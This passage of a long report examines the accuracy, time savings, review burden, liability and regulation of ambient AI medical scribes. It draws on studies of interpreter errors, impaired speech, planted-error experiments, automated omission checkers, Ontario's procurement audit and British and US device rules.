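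Reddy and colleagues' comparison of eleven AI scribes with human note-takers included two visits with accented speakers. The human notes scored 39.6 and 41.8 out of 50 on these visits, and the scribes' notes scored 36.3 and 38.7, according to a news report reposted in Awesome Capital's *Physicians beat AI scribes* (2026). These gaps of about three points were small compared with the 23.5-point gap in a visit about back pain. Federal Practitioner reported that gap, and also reported that gaps were wider where there was background noise or a mask. Each visit had a different medical problem, so none of these gaps can be attributed to the accent, noise or mask alone.

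### Interpreters, relatives and other languages

More than 26 million people in the United States prefer a language other than English, and many see a doctor through an interpreter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five visits in Spanish and English in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes, then played recordings of them to two commercial scribes. One scribe carried 55% of the mistakes into its notes and the other 60%.

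The interpreter's mistakes about the patient's words reached the notes more often than mistakes about the doctor's words. For the patient, 80% of the mistakes reached one scribe's notes and 100% reached the other's. For the doctor, the figures were 30% and 20%. These percentages are rough because there were only ten mistakes of each kind, but the difference is large.

In one visit, the patient said in Spanish that he didn't hear well and sometimes had a ringing in his ear. The interpreter left out the first part, and one scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", which contradicted what he had said. In another visit, the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, but one scribe picked it up from the Spanish.

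The mistakes that stayed out of the notes are also troubling, because they can still mislead patients. One doctor advised two tablets of extra-strength Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes gave the correct six hours, so Rabotin and colleagues rightly counted this as a mistake that did not spread. But the patient left with the wrong dosing instructions, and nothing in the chart would warn the next doctor. A written summary in Spanish might correct her, but highlighting the doctor's English words might not.

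Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also described drafts that mixed up speakers when family members, staff or interpreters were in the room. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. A SOAP-section classifier can't prevent this error, because a statement about a transplant belongs under Subjective whether the patient or the spouse had the operation.

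Such visits are normal in India. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, describe consultations of about two minutes in crowded clinics, where relatives speak for the patient and people switch languages within a sentence. The team found no large public set of real Indian visits for testing scribes, only one collection of 162 conversations in English, Hindi and Kannada that was not public. They also interviewed staff at four organizations that build or deploy scribes there. Each used its own private data and measures, so a hospital can't compare one product with another. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* also reports few datasets for Arabic, whose dialects differ widely.

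### Speech impairments

The clearest failures involve patients with impaired speech. Draper and colleagues ran public recordings of five speech conditions through their scribe. It recognized nearly every word from speakers with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder, but did much worse with phonological impairment, in which a speaker confuses or simplifies speech sounds. The recordings weren't medical conversations, so the team tested only the transcripts. A language model might have repaired some errors, but only if enough of the words were correct.

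Stroke, Parkinson's disease and other neurological illnesses can cause dysarthria, which is slurred or weak speech from poor muscle control. Many of these patients see doctors often. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), every model became less accurate as dysarthria became more severe, with the steepest drop between the second and third severity levels. A scribe that works well with mild slurring could therefore fail suddenly as a patient's disease progresses, and a clinic couldn't detect this by testing it only at an early visit.

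Training a recognizer on one person's voice can help a great deal. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) describes a version of Whisper that was tuned to a single speaker with severe dysarthria and reached word error rates of 9.7% and 7.8%, close to what good recognizers achieve with non-native speakers. But the speaker had to supply recordings first, which is realistic for an app he uses every day and much less so for a clinic he visits twice a year.

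Up to 40% of stroke survivors have some communication impairment, according to *SONIVA database*, and about a third have aphasia, which affects the choice and understanding of words. Better recognition of sounds wouldn't be enough for patients with aphasia, who may say "left" when they mean "right". Even a perfect transcript would then record the wrong side.

### Mental-health visits

Ferracane and Konam's classifier did no worse on the Plan section for psychiatrists' patients. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) looked at scribes in mental health care instead. It compared 20,302 notes from annual checkups in Massachusetts. A quarter came from visits with an AI scribe, a quarter from visits with a human scribe, and the rest from visits with no scribe.

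GPT-4o rated the psychiatric symptoms in each note, and the AI-scribed notes scored higher than the others in all six categories. Yet 14% of visits with an AI scribe led to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a mental-health referral, compared with 17% of visits without a scribe in the same period. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of any of these outcomes were 17% lower for visits with an AI scribe.

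Most of that difference came from diagnosis codes, which appeared in 9% of AI-scribed visits and 12% of unscribed ones. Prescriptions and referrals differed little. Castro and colleagues suggest that doctors may pay less attention when software takes the notes. But doctors who adopt scribes early may also differ from other doctors, and the team had no data on the doctors. Nobody compared the notes with recordings, so the study has no error rate. The study does show that fuller notes about a patient's mood didn't lead to more treatment.

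Patients may also say less when they know that software is listening. The University of Edinburgh reported in August 2026 that a review of 27 articles on AI scribes by Seuren, Williams and Cresswell found a risk of patients holding back about substance abuse, domestic abuse or mental health. The review also found that scribes can miss gestures, facial expressions and emotional state. Comparing the note with the transcript would catch none of this, because the transcript lacks the same information, such as domestic abuse that a patient decided not to mention.

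## Can a doctor's review catch the errors and still save time?

Fox and colleagues found errors in about a third of the notes drafted by three commercial AI scribes. At the start of their audit, they mention the usual reassurance that a clinician reads and signs every AI-drafted note. No doctor had corrected the notes they audited, so careful review could in principle have removed every error. But clinics buy scribes to save time, and every minute a doctor spends checking a draft reduces the saving.

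### How much time do scribes save?

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), one of the first randomized trials of AI scribes, assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. After two months, the Nabla group had cut its time in notes by 9.5% relative to the usual-care group. The DAX group's 1.7% cut could have been due to chance.

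The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which lowered the average time saved. If all the time saved with Nabla came from the 29.5% of visits in which doctors used it, they saved about a third of their note-writing time in each of those visits. In UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the researchers caution that results from a short trial at one academic center may not apply to other clinics.

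*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports on Abridge's scribe at the University of Wisconsin. The trial's 66 clinicians started using the scribe in three waves, in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which physicians used two products. One saved more time than the other, as also happened at UCLA, so one scribe's results are a poor guide to another's.

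The largest comparison, which was not randomized, tracked 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI scribe (Rotenstein and colleagues, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*). Clinicians who used scribes in more than half of their visits had three times the reduction in documentation time, but only 32% of adopters used them that often, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. RheumNow reported that time in the record outside working hours did not change significantly.

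Two smaller studies measured the time saved per visit. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) compares clinicians in Hawaii before and during a three-month pilot of Abridge. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) describes a Singapore study in which trained observers timed nine clinicians through 169 consultations, because the record system's logs may not capture all the time doctors spend on notes.

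| Study | Comparison | Time saved on notes |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Randomized, two scribes and usual care | 9.5% with Nabla, no clear saving with DAX |
| Afshar and Baumann | Randomized starting dates | About 20 minutes per eight-hour day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Adopters and non-adopters | 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours |
| Harvey and colleagues | Before and during, frequent users only | 13.6 minutes per day, or 1.5 per appointment |
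| Tan | Same clinicians with and without the scribe | 0.8 minutes per consultation |

The Singapore doctors spent a larger share of the consultation looking at the patient (77.1%, up from 69.6%), but the total time per patient hardly changed. Adopters in Rotenstein's study spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer in the record overall, so some of the saved time may have gone into other screen work.

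Pooled results are less consistent than the table suggests. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies, 14 of which supplied a pooled effect on documentation workload of −0.71 standard deviations (a measure of how much values vary). In Singapore, the standard deviation without the scribe was 2.7 minutes per consultation, so an effect of that size would have saved 1.9 minutes there, but the observed saving was 0.8. The studies in the meta-analysis varied considerably and were generally of low quality. Another meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, put the effect on documentation time at −0.24, with a confidence interval from −1.10 to 0.61, which includes no saving.

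Large totals can also mislead. Ekstrom reports that more than 7,000 physicians at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, saved nearly 16,000 hours in ten weeks. That is an average of about 2.3 hours each, or 14 minutes a week. Harvey and colleagues report almost the same total for Kaiser, but over a full year. If that is right, the average saving was less than three minutes a week.

### Burnout improves more than the clock

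Clinicians often feel better with a scribe even when the measured time saving is small. In the UCLA trial, scores for task load and exhaustion improved with both scribes. Some of the gains could have been due to chance, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm them. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion was 56.1% without the scribe and 35.4% with it. Professional fulfillment rose too, but not significantly, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

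*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days across several centers, but the study had no comparison group. The fall in Hawaii, from 59.5% to 50.6%, was not statistically significant. Clinicians in every trial inevitably knew whether they had a scribe, so relief at getting one may account for part of these changes.

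The Hawaii pilot also shows that clinicians' impressions of time saved can differ widely from measured time. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week on the record outside clinic. During it, only 6 said so. Yet according to the record system's logs, frequent users' after-hours time fell by just 3.6 minutes a day, which could have been chance. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the scribe reduces mental effort more than time. That is a real benefit, but it means that doctors who feel they have hours to spare for checking notes may be wrong.

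### What doctors change in the drafts

Doctors notice mistakes in automated notes. Doctors in the UCLA trial rated the frequency of clinically significant inaccuracies at 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale, close to "occasionally". In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, 28 of 33 comments about accuracy and 16 of 21 about completeness were negative, although most comments about overall quality were positive.

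Doctors differ widely in how many notes they correct. Of the 141 British general practitioners who used scribes in the survey by Blease and colleagues, 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. In the same group, 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Clinicians in Hawaii rated 494 drafts and reported that 21.1% needed no editing and 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. Many drafts contain no important error, so a doctor may have read a note even if they didn't edit it.

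Some of the editing concerns layout. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and details of tests, but also moved surgical history into its own field, put imaging results in a separate section and turned narratives into numbered plans. This reorganizing takes time that clinicians could spend checking the note's accuracy, and a better template could do much of it for them.

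Light editing doesn't necessarily mean that a draft was good. Morse and colleagues compared the history section of Included Health's drafts with the versions that clinicians signed. The drafts were 4% longer, and an automatic measure of similarity in meaning scored the pairs at 0.97 out of 1. The team treated the signed notes as correct because the company requires clinicians to review every draft thoroughly. But the two versions would look just as similar if clinicians had signed most drafts without reading them closely, and changing a dose from 5 to 10 would barely change the score.

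The team then trained a model on about 130,000 pairs of drafts and signed notes to learn the clinicians' edits. The model shortened the history by 17% but removed some relevant negatives (statements like "no fever"). A model trained this way also learns to leave in whatever errors the clinicians overlooked.

Clinician-written notes are an imperfect standard too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues audited 98 of them from two public collections of consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy.

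### What review misses

The most direct test of review is to plant errors in drafts and see whether doctors catch them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues did this with AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. The figure may not carry over to scribes, because doctors review those notes just after holding the visit, but it is the best available warning that doctors can read a draft without correcting its errors.

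Other results are more encouraging. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes six physicians who worked from AI drafts of discharge notes. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the passage, but the least experienced left it in. A detection rate can't be estimated from a single error. O'Kane and colleagues cite a larger effect in speech-recognition notes, where human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

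Speech-recognition errors are often easy to spot, which may explain that result. Meijer and de Jong, the Amsterdam cardiologists, saw the stomach drug pantoprazole become *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol become a report that the patient was having no fun. A language model's mistakes more often look normal, such as "losartan 100 mg" in place of 50 mg.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. In the best experiment on it in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but twelve of the other forty were wrong. On those twelve, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists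 and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Doctors come to trust a scribe in much the same way, through a run of good drafts. Fluent prose may strengthen the effect, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this. Bias might be weaker with scribes, because the radiologists saw the suggestion while forming their opinion, whereas a doctor reading a draft has already examined the patient and decided on the treatment. Ekstrom considers it an open question how automation bias carries over to drafted notes.

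Omissions are probably harder to notice than false statements, for doctors as well as patients. If the draft for the invented visit gives the wrong dose of losartan, the doctor may notice that it differs from what she remembers prescribing. If the draft leaves out the kidney blood test, nothing in the Plan looks wrong, so she has to recall the whole plan herself and compare it with the page, which is much of the work the scribe was supposed to save.

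The planted-error study doesn't quite fit this argument, since physicians found omissions about as often as false statements. But that study used messages, and the physicians may have had the patient's question in front of them to compare with the answer. After a conversation, a doctor has no such text to check the note against without opening the transcript.

Errors are harder to catch when review is delayed. Clinicians in the Wisconsin trial saw a median of 50 patients a week, so one who signed notes at the end of the week would have to tell dozens of conversations apart from memory. A doctor who writes a late note herself has to reconstruct the visit and might notice what she has forgotten, but a scribe gives her a complete-looking draft however little she remembers. Clinicians have reported not recognizing their own notes, or not remembering the patient at the next visit, according to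 the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*. Typing a note probably helps a doctor remember the visit, so using a scribe may leave her remembering less of what she needs to check the draft.

In hospitals, the doctor who reviews a note may not have heard the conversation. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten junior doctors in Ireland after simulated ward rounds with an AI scribe. One said the tool "creates another job", since someone has to check the notes. Another suggested having one intern check and print them all while the others did urgent work. That would save time, but an intern who missed part of the round could correct a transcription error such as "axial dressing" to Aquacel, a brand of wound dressing, yet could not tell that the note had left out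 an X-ray the surgeon ordered during that part.

### Links, attestations and sample audits

Evidence links should make false statements quicker to check. A doctor who doubts "losartan 100 mg" can click on it and read "50 milligrams once a day" without searching the transcript. This works only if the link is right and she either doubts the sentence or clicks links routinely. Even the best system in the MEDIQA-OE competition often cited the wrong turns of the conversation or missed the right ones. None of the randomized trials compared doctors who had links with doctors who didn't, so the links' effect on errors in signed notes is unknown.

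Links from the note to the transcript don't help a doctor find omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. A scribe could instead list the utterances that no sentence in the note cites, but most of a visit is chat and repetition, so the list would be too long to read. A SOAP-section classifier could shorten it by keeping only the uncited utterances that it labels Plan. Abridge's 2020 classifier was not accurate enough for this, since about two thirds of its Plan labels were wrong and doctors would soon stop checking the list. A current language model that lists the doctor's orders would probably do better.

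Another safeguard is to make clinicians confirm that they have reviewed the note. Included Health coaches its clinicians to read every draft and watch for invented content, and the Hawaii pilot relied on clinicians to audit their own notes before filing them. Confirmation records that the doctor accepted the note, which matters for responsibility, but a tired doctor can tick the box without reading the note. A prompt to confirm each new drug and dose would at least direct the doctor's attention to those details.

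Audits of samples can't fix the note on the screen, but they can reveal a fault that recurs. At Davis, physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that the scribe helped to write, or 4.7%, as Taylor and colleagues report. If a product makes a particular mistake in 1% of notes, a random sample of $n$ notes contains at least one example with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

which reaches 95% at about 300 notes. The auditor still has to recognize the mistake, and for an omission that means having the recording or transcript. Abridge deleted those after 30 days in the Hawaii pilot, and Included Health doesn't keep transcripts, so an auditor would have to work quickly or not at all.

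One audit before purchase isn't enough either. The Wisconsin team couldn't control when the vendor updated the scribe and got no warning of changes, so every two weeks it tested measures of documentation and use for sudden shifts. It also had a language model score 7,966 notes. They averaged 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness, which covers major omissions, but language models aren't good at noticing omissions, so the score offers little reassurance.

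### Automated checkers

AI reviewers don't reliably detect missing facts, at least when simply asked whether a note is complete. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues took notes that matched their transcripts, removed one fact from each, and had AI reviewers examine single notes, as a clinic would. The two most sensitive of their eight basic designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the question, asking it eight times and using software to improve the prompt didn't produce a usable detector. The reviewers that did poorly included one that Composo, the team's employer, uses in its own evaluations, which makes the result more credible.

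Asking a model whether anything is missing gives it no text to examine. Detection improved when the team broke the task into steps, first listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one appeared in the note. They did this both with a series of separate checks and with one long prompt. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 notes, assuming that 154 have an omission, the same share as in Fox and colleagues' audit.

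| Checker | Omissions caught | Omissions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks eight times whether the note is accurate and complete | 65 | 89 | 272 |
| Lists the facts, then checks each separately | 38 | 116 | 23 |
| Does the same in one long prompt | 57 | 97 | 52 |

The method with separate checks also shows which fact is missing, so a doctor can judge the alert in seconds. The single prompt costs about a tenth as much when a clinic checks one note per visit. But both methods miss most omissions, and the team had to recalibrate the single prompt for notes from real scribes.

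Both methods also failed to detect omissions when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading. Such omissions are often harmless, but a fact can matter more under one heading than another, and a checker that accepts it anywhere in the note will miss the omission.

Automated checkers are better at catching false statements than omissions. On a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had marked the errors, the best basic design caught 51.3% of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, without a transcript to compare them with. It would therefore make sense to use the software to flag doubtful doses and examinations while the doctor concentrates on what is missing. The danger is that the doctor takes the absence of an alert as proof that the note is complete.

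### Is there time for careful checking?

The time saved leaves little room for a doctor's review. The average note in Hawaii had 6,121 characters (roughly 1,000 words) during the pilot, 7% more than before. Reading it once at 250 words a minute takes about four minutes, and the frequent users spent only 5.6 minutes on each note in total. Some of that text is probably medication lists and old results that doctors don't need to reread every time. Still, an extra 1.5 minutes of checking per note would use up the entire saving.

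Checking a draft against the transcript takes longer than reading the draft alone. A 15-minute visit at 150 spoken words a minute produces a 2,250-word transcript, which takes nine minutes to read at 250 words a minute. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, while the Singapore doctors took 5.3 minutes to write a note without a scribe. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports another simulation, in which the scribe cut documentation from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, but visits were not significantly shorter once clinicians had reviewed and edited the notes.

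The published savings also depend on how thoroughly the doctors in each study checked their notes, which nobody measured. A doctor who signs notes without reading them saves the most time, and in the logs this appears as a large benefit of the scribe. Some of the saved time goes to other things. In Rotenstein's study, clinicians who adopted scribes saw slightly more patients, which brought in about $167 a month per clinician.

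*AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* that found the same gap across the field. Of 52 studies published between 2023 and 2026, four were randomized trials. Satisfaction was consistently high, but formal accuracy audits were rare and found substantial error rates. The reviewers propose a checklist, REDI-ADS, that would require technical tests and agreed definitions of errors before a clinic starts using a scribe, and safety monitoring afterwards. Similarly, none of the six published evaluations in Ekstrom's sample included a structured comparison of AI and human notes.

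A trial could settle much of this by timing doctors and comparing their signed notes with recordings of the visits. Meanwhile, since drafts are ready about a minute after a visit, or within seconds at Included Health, a doctor could read just the Plan aloud before the patient leaves. For the woman with the cough, that would take about 20 seconds, and she and the doctor would both still remember the blood test.

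## Who is responsible for a wrong note?

Careful checking can use up the time a scribe saves, yet most legal systems rely on the doctor to do it. Suppose the note for the woman with the cough gives the losartan dose as 100 milligrams instead of 50, the doctor signs it, and a colleague later renews the drug at the wrong dose. The doctor approved the figure, but the vendor's software wrote it and the clinic chose the software. A purchasing agency may have put the product on an approved list, and a regulator decided whether anyone had to test it before sale. Any of them might have prevented the mistake, but their duties to the patient differ greatly.

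### What the law expects of each

NHS England describes liability for AI products as complex and largely uncharted, with little case law. Legal writers mostly base their arguments on AI that reads scans or assists surgeons, so their conclusions need some adapting for AI scribes.

In the United States, the usual claim is malpractice. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, defines this as a departure from the standard of care that harms a patient. The standard is the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide. A doctor who signed the losartan note without reading it would struggle to meet that standard. But if the pharmacist caught the dosing error and the patient was not harmed, the patient would have no malpractice claim.

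When AI only assists, most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, and the patient may also sue the hospital that employs the doctor. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* explains that this is because a clinician can independently assess what an assistive tool produces, whereas the developer should be responsible for an autonomous tool that the clinic used correctly. A scribe whose notes need sign-off is an assistive tool. The doctor can judge every sentence in its draft, but this reasoning is weaker for information the draft left out.

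Hospitals can also be held liable for their staff's negligence (vicarious liability). Under English law, NHS trusts and general practices have a non-delegable duty of care, which they can't pass to a contractor. If no specific party is found liable, or the supplier has too little liability cover, the claim can fall on the trust or practice. The trust or practice could still take legal action against the supplier, so NHS England advises organizations to set out each side's responsibilities in the contract.

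A product liability claim against the vendor requires a defect. One wrong dose may not be enough to show one, especially if the vendor has warned that drafts need review. A recurring fault, such as the missing diagnoses in Scribe A's notes, looks more like a defect. A clinic that adapts the product may share the blame. If its own template ended every symptom list with "All other systems negative", the clinic would be partly responsible for the invented answers. NHS England wants contracts to cover templates for this reason.

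Japan has a simpler rule. A 2018 health ministry notification treats AI strictly as a tool and leaves final diagnostic responsibility with the physician, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*. The paper questions whether this is still adequate now that AI has more influence on triage and decisions.

### Should the signer carry all of it?

The best argument for holding the doctor who signs the note responsible is that she knows the most about the visit and can correct the draft before anyone acts on it. She heard the conversation, examined the patient and chose the treatment. The rule also gives the patient one person to hold to account. If doctors could blame the software, some would read their drafts less carefully. Dr. Paul Forman, a family doctor quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), finds scribes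 very valuable but still believes the physician is responsible.

The argument against blaming the doctor is that blame improves safety only if the person blamed can prevent the error, and physicians missed most of the errors that researchers planted in AI-drafted messages. Doctors also have little control over the product. The hospital usually chooses it, and the vendor can change it without notice, as happened during the Wisconsin trial. If Scribe A drops the diagnosis from hundreds of doctors' notes, each doctor may or may not fix her own, and the vendor may never learn of the fault. A vendor that is never held responsible for errors also has less reason to look for them.

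The clinician who signs a note should probably answer for mistakes that an attentive reading would have caught, such as the wrong dose of a drug she prescribed minutes earlier. Blaming her alone for omissions and recurring faults is much harder to justify, because only the vendor and the buyer can test hundreds of notes and see the pattern.

### How Ontario chose its scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, ran a test but gave the results little weight when it chose its approved scribe vendors. Doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists can buy a scribe from these vendors or from others. In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) described how the agency had made its choice.

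Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits, and the bidders sent back the notes their scribes produced. Medical professionals from two provincial health organizations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, checked the notes for accuracy and completeness. They found problems in the notes from all 20 vendors that Supply Ontario later approved.

| Problem in the notes | Approved vendors |
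|---|---|
| Fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key details of the patient's mental health missing in at least one test | 17 |
| Such details missing in both tests | 6 |

Two recordings per vendor are too few to estimate any product's error rate. But the test was probably lenient, because the vendors worked unobserved. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and sent the best result.

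These results barely affected the scores. The accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of 530 points (4%), while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 159 (30%). Vendors needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for any single criterion. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, so it would have passed without any points for accuracy.

OntarioMD told doctors in its guidelines to review the notes, but the AI scribes didn't have to make doctors confirm that they had done so. The Auditor General recommended making confirmation compulsory and, when evaluating vendors, giving accuracy more weight, setting minimum scores and holding live demonstrations. Supply Ontario rejected the extra weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together gave accuracy enough weight. It accepted minimum scores and agreed to consider live demonstrations. It promised only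 to work out with vendors whether compulsory confirmation was feasible.

The provincial ministry that leads on AI accepted all five recommendations addressed to it, but none of them concerned scribes. The government has said it had already acted on some of the audit's recommendations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a record of a policy meeting where Auditor General Shelley Spence presented her findings.

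Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that errors in "2024-era scribes" were not news, that better systems had since appeared, and that every serious deployment assumes clinicians will review the notes. Participants in the C.D. Howe meeting said the findings applied to later tools, in use through the summer of 2025. On either date, the results are weak evidence of how accurate the same vendors' products are now. But the commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues audited in August 2026 still made errors in about a third of their notes, so newer products haven't eliminated the problem.

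Falk's objection also doesn't answer the criticism of the scoring, which would have let through an inaccurate scribe in any year. If every deployment depends on review, asking doctors to confirm that they have done it seems a modest demand. Spence made a similar request when her own doctor used a scribe, asking for someone to look at the transcript afterwards.

Device regulation doesn't fill this gap in Canada, because scribes generally fall outside Health Canada's rules for medical devices, as one participant in the C.D. Howe meeting noted. Buyers therefore do most of the vetting. A later national program did include live demonstrations, and its external advisers helped test the vendors. The program offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a funded one-year license, and more than 10,000 clinicians registered within two weeks.

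### England's registry and the device question

The Ontario audit cited England as a model because NHS England's April 2025 guidance told health organizations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. Eleven weeks after the audit came out, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), under which an ordinary scribe isn't a medical device.

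The MHRA's reasoning depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. British law defines a medical device by purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The MHRA classes transcribing a visit, summarizing it or drafting a letter for the clinician to review as administrative work, even if the result is useful for treatment. This appears to relax its earlier guidance, which, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, treated software as a device if it summarized consultations and the summaries went into the patient's record.

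Doctors' groups objected to the ruling. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) warned that regulators might treat similar products differently because of how vendors market them. It also argued that any summary informing diagnosis or treatment is "decision support in all but name". BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports critics' concern that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The Next Web points out that vendors have an incentive to sell scribes as passive transcribers, since those sold as clinical assistants must complete a process that transcribers avoid.

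Class I status offered less protection than it may suggest, because the law requires outside certification only for Class IIa and above. But makers of any medical device must monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. An ordinary scribe's maker has no such duty under device law, so if the scribe leaves the same warning out of notes in fifty clinics, the regulator may never hear of it.

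NHS England still requires suppliers of any digital health product to assess its clinical safety, whether or not it is a device. Its public *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 scribe companies on October 8, 2026. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their applications are complete. It does not endorse the products and leaves assurance to each local organization. The official notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, made Class I status a condition of entry, which no longer fits the MHRA's position. Current guidance asks for MHRA registration only where it applies.

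Much of the responsibility therefore returns to hospitals and clinicians. NHS England and the MHRA told hospital leaders in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that users must review and approve anything a scribe produces before relying on it for care. Boards should secure contracts that let them monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to the underlying AI model. A small general practice may not have the staff for this. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint about scribes sold to British clinicians, identifies a lack of support for people who want to verify a product's regulatory status.

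### When a drafted diagnosis or order changes the rules

The MHRA gives nine examples of where the line falls. The table applies them to the invented visit.

| What the scribe does | Medical device in Britain? |
|---|---|
| Writes "Cough probably due to lisinopril" because the doctor said so | No |
| Drafts the kidney test order that the doctor asked for, and she confirms it | No |
| Suggests a clinical code for a cough, which the patient mentioned | No |
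| Names lisinopril as the likely cause when the doctor hasn't | Yes |
| Suggests a follow-up test that nobody mentioned | Yes |
| Decides that a kidney test is needed and orders it without asking | Yes |
| Only summarizes the visit, but the vendor advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes |

A product that only sorts what people said into SOAP sections would probably not be a device either. Labeling a sentence "Assessment" records that the doctor made a judgment but doesn't add a new one. Google's g-AMIE would probably be a device, because it drafts its own assessment and plan for a physician to approve.

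A disclaimer doesn't stop a scribe from being a medical device. One of the MHRA's examples is a scribe with an optional feature that generates "insights", including possible diagnoses. It is a device even though it comes with a warning that these don't replace traditional diagnosis. Manufacturers must also reassess whether their product is a device every time they change it, because an update that adds suggested treatments can turn an ordinary scribe into one. Even without an update, a doctor might type an instruction that makes the language model suggest a diagnosis, so NHS England wants suppliers to build in safeguards against this.

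The rules are less strict about fabrications. According to the MHRA, unintended output doesn't in itself give a product a new purpose, although manufacturers must design against known hazards such as hallucination. Nine of the Ontario vendors' scribes added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned. If a vendor offered such suggestions as a feature, the scribe would be a medical device in Britain. Adding them by mistake probably wouldn't make it one, even though the patient could end up with the same unwanted blood test.

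### The United States

US law also excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, such as billing and appointment scheduling, from its definition of a medical device, according to the statute quoted in *Step 2* of an online guide from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The quoted examples don't mention clinical notes, but the FDA has previously indicated that software that helps with clinical documentation counts as administrative support, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). An ordinary scribe is therefore probably not a device in the United States either.

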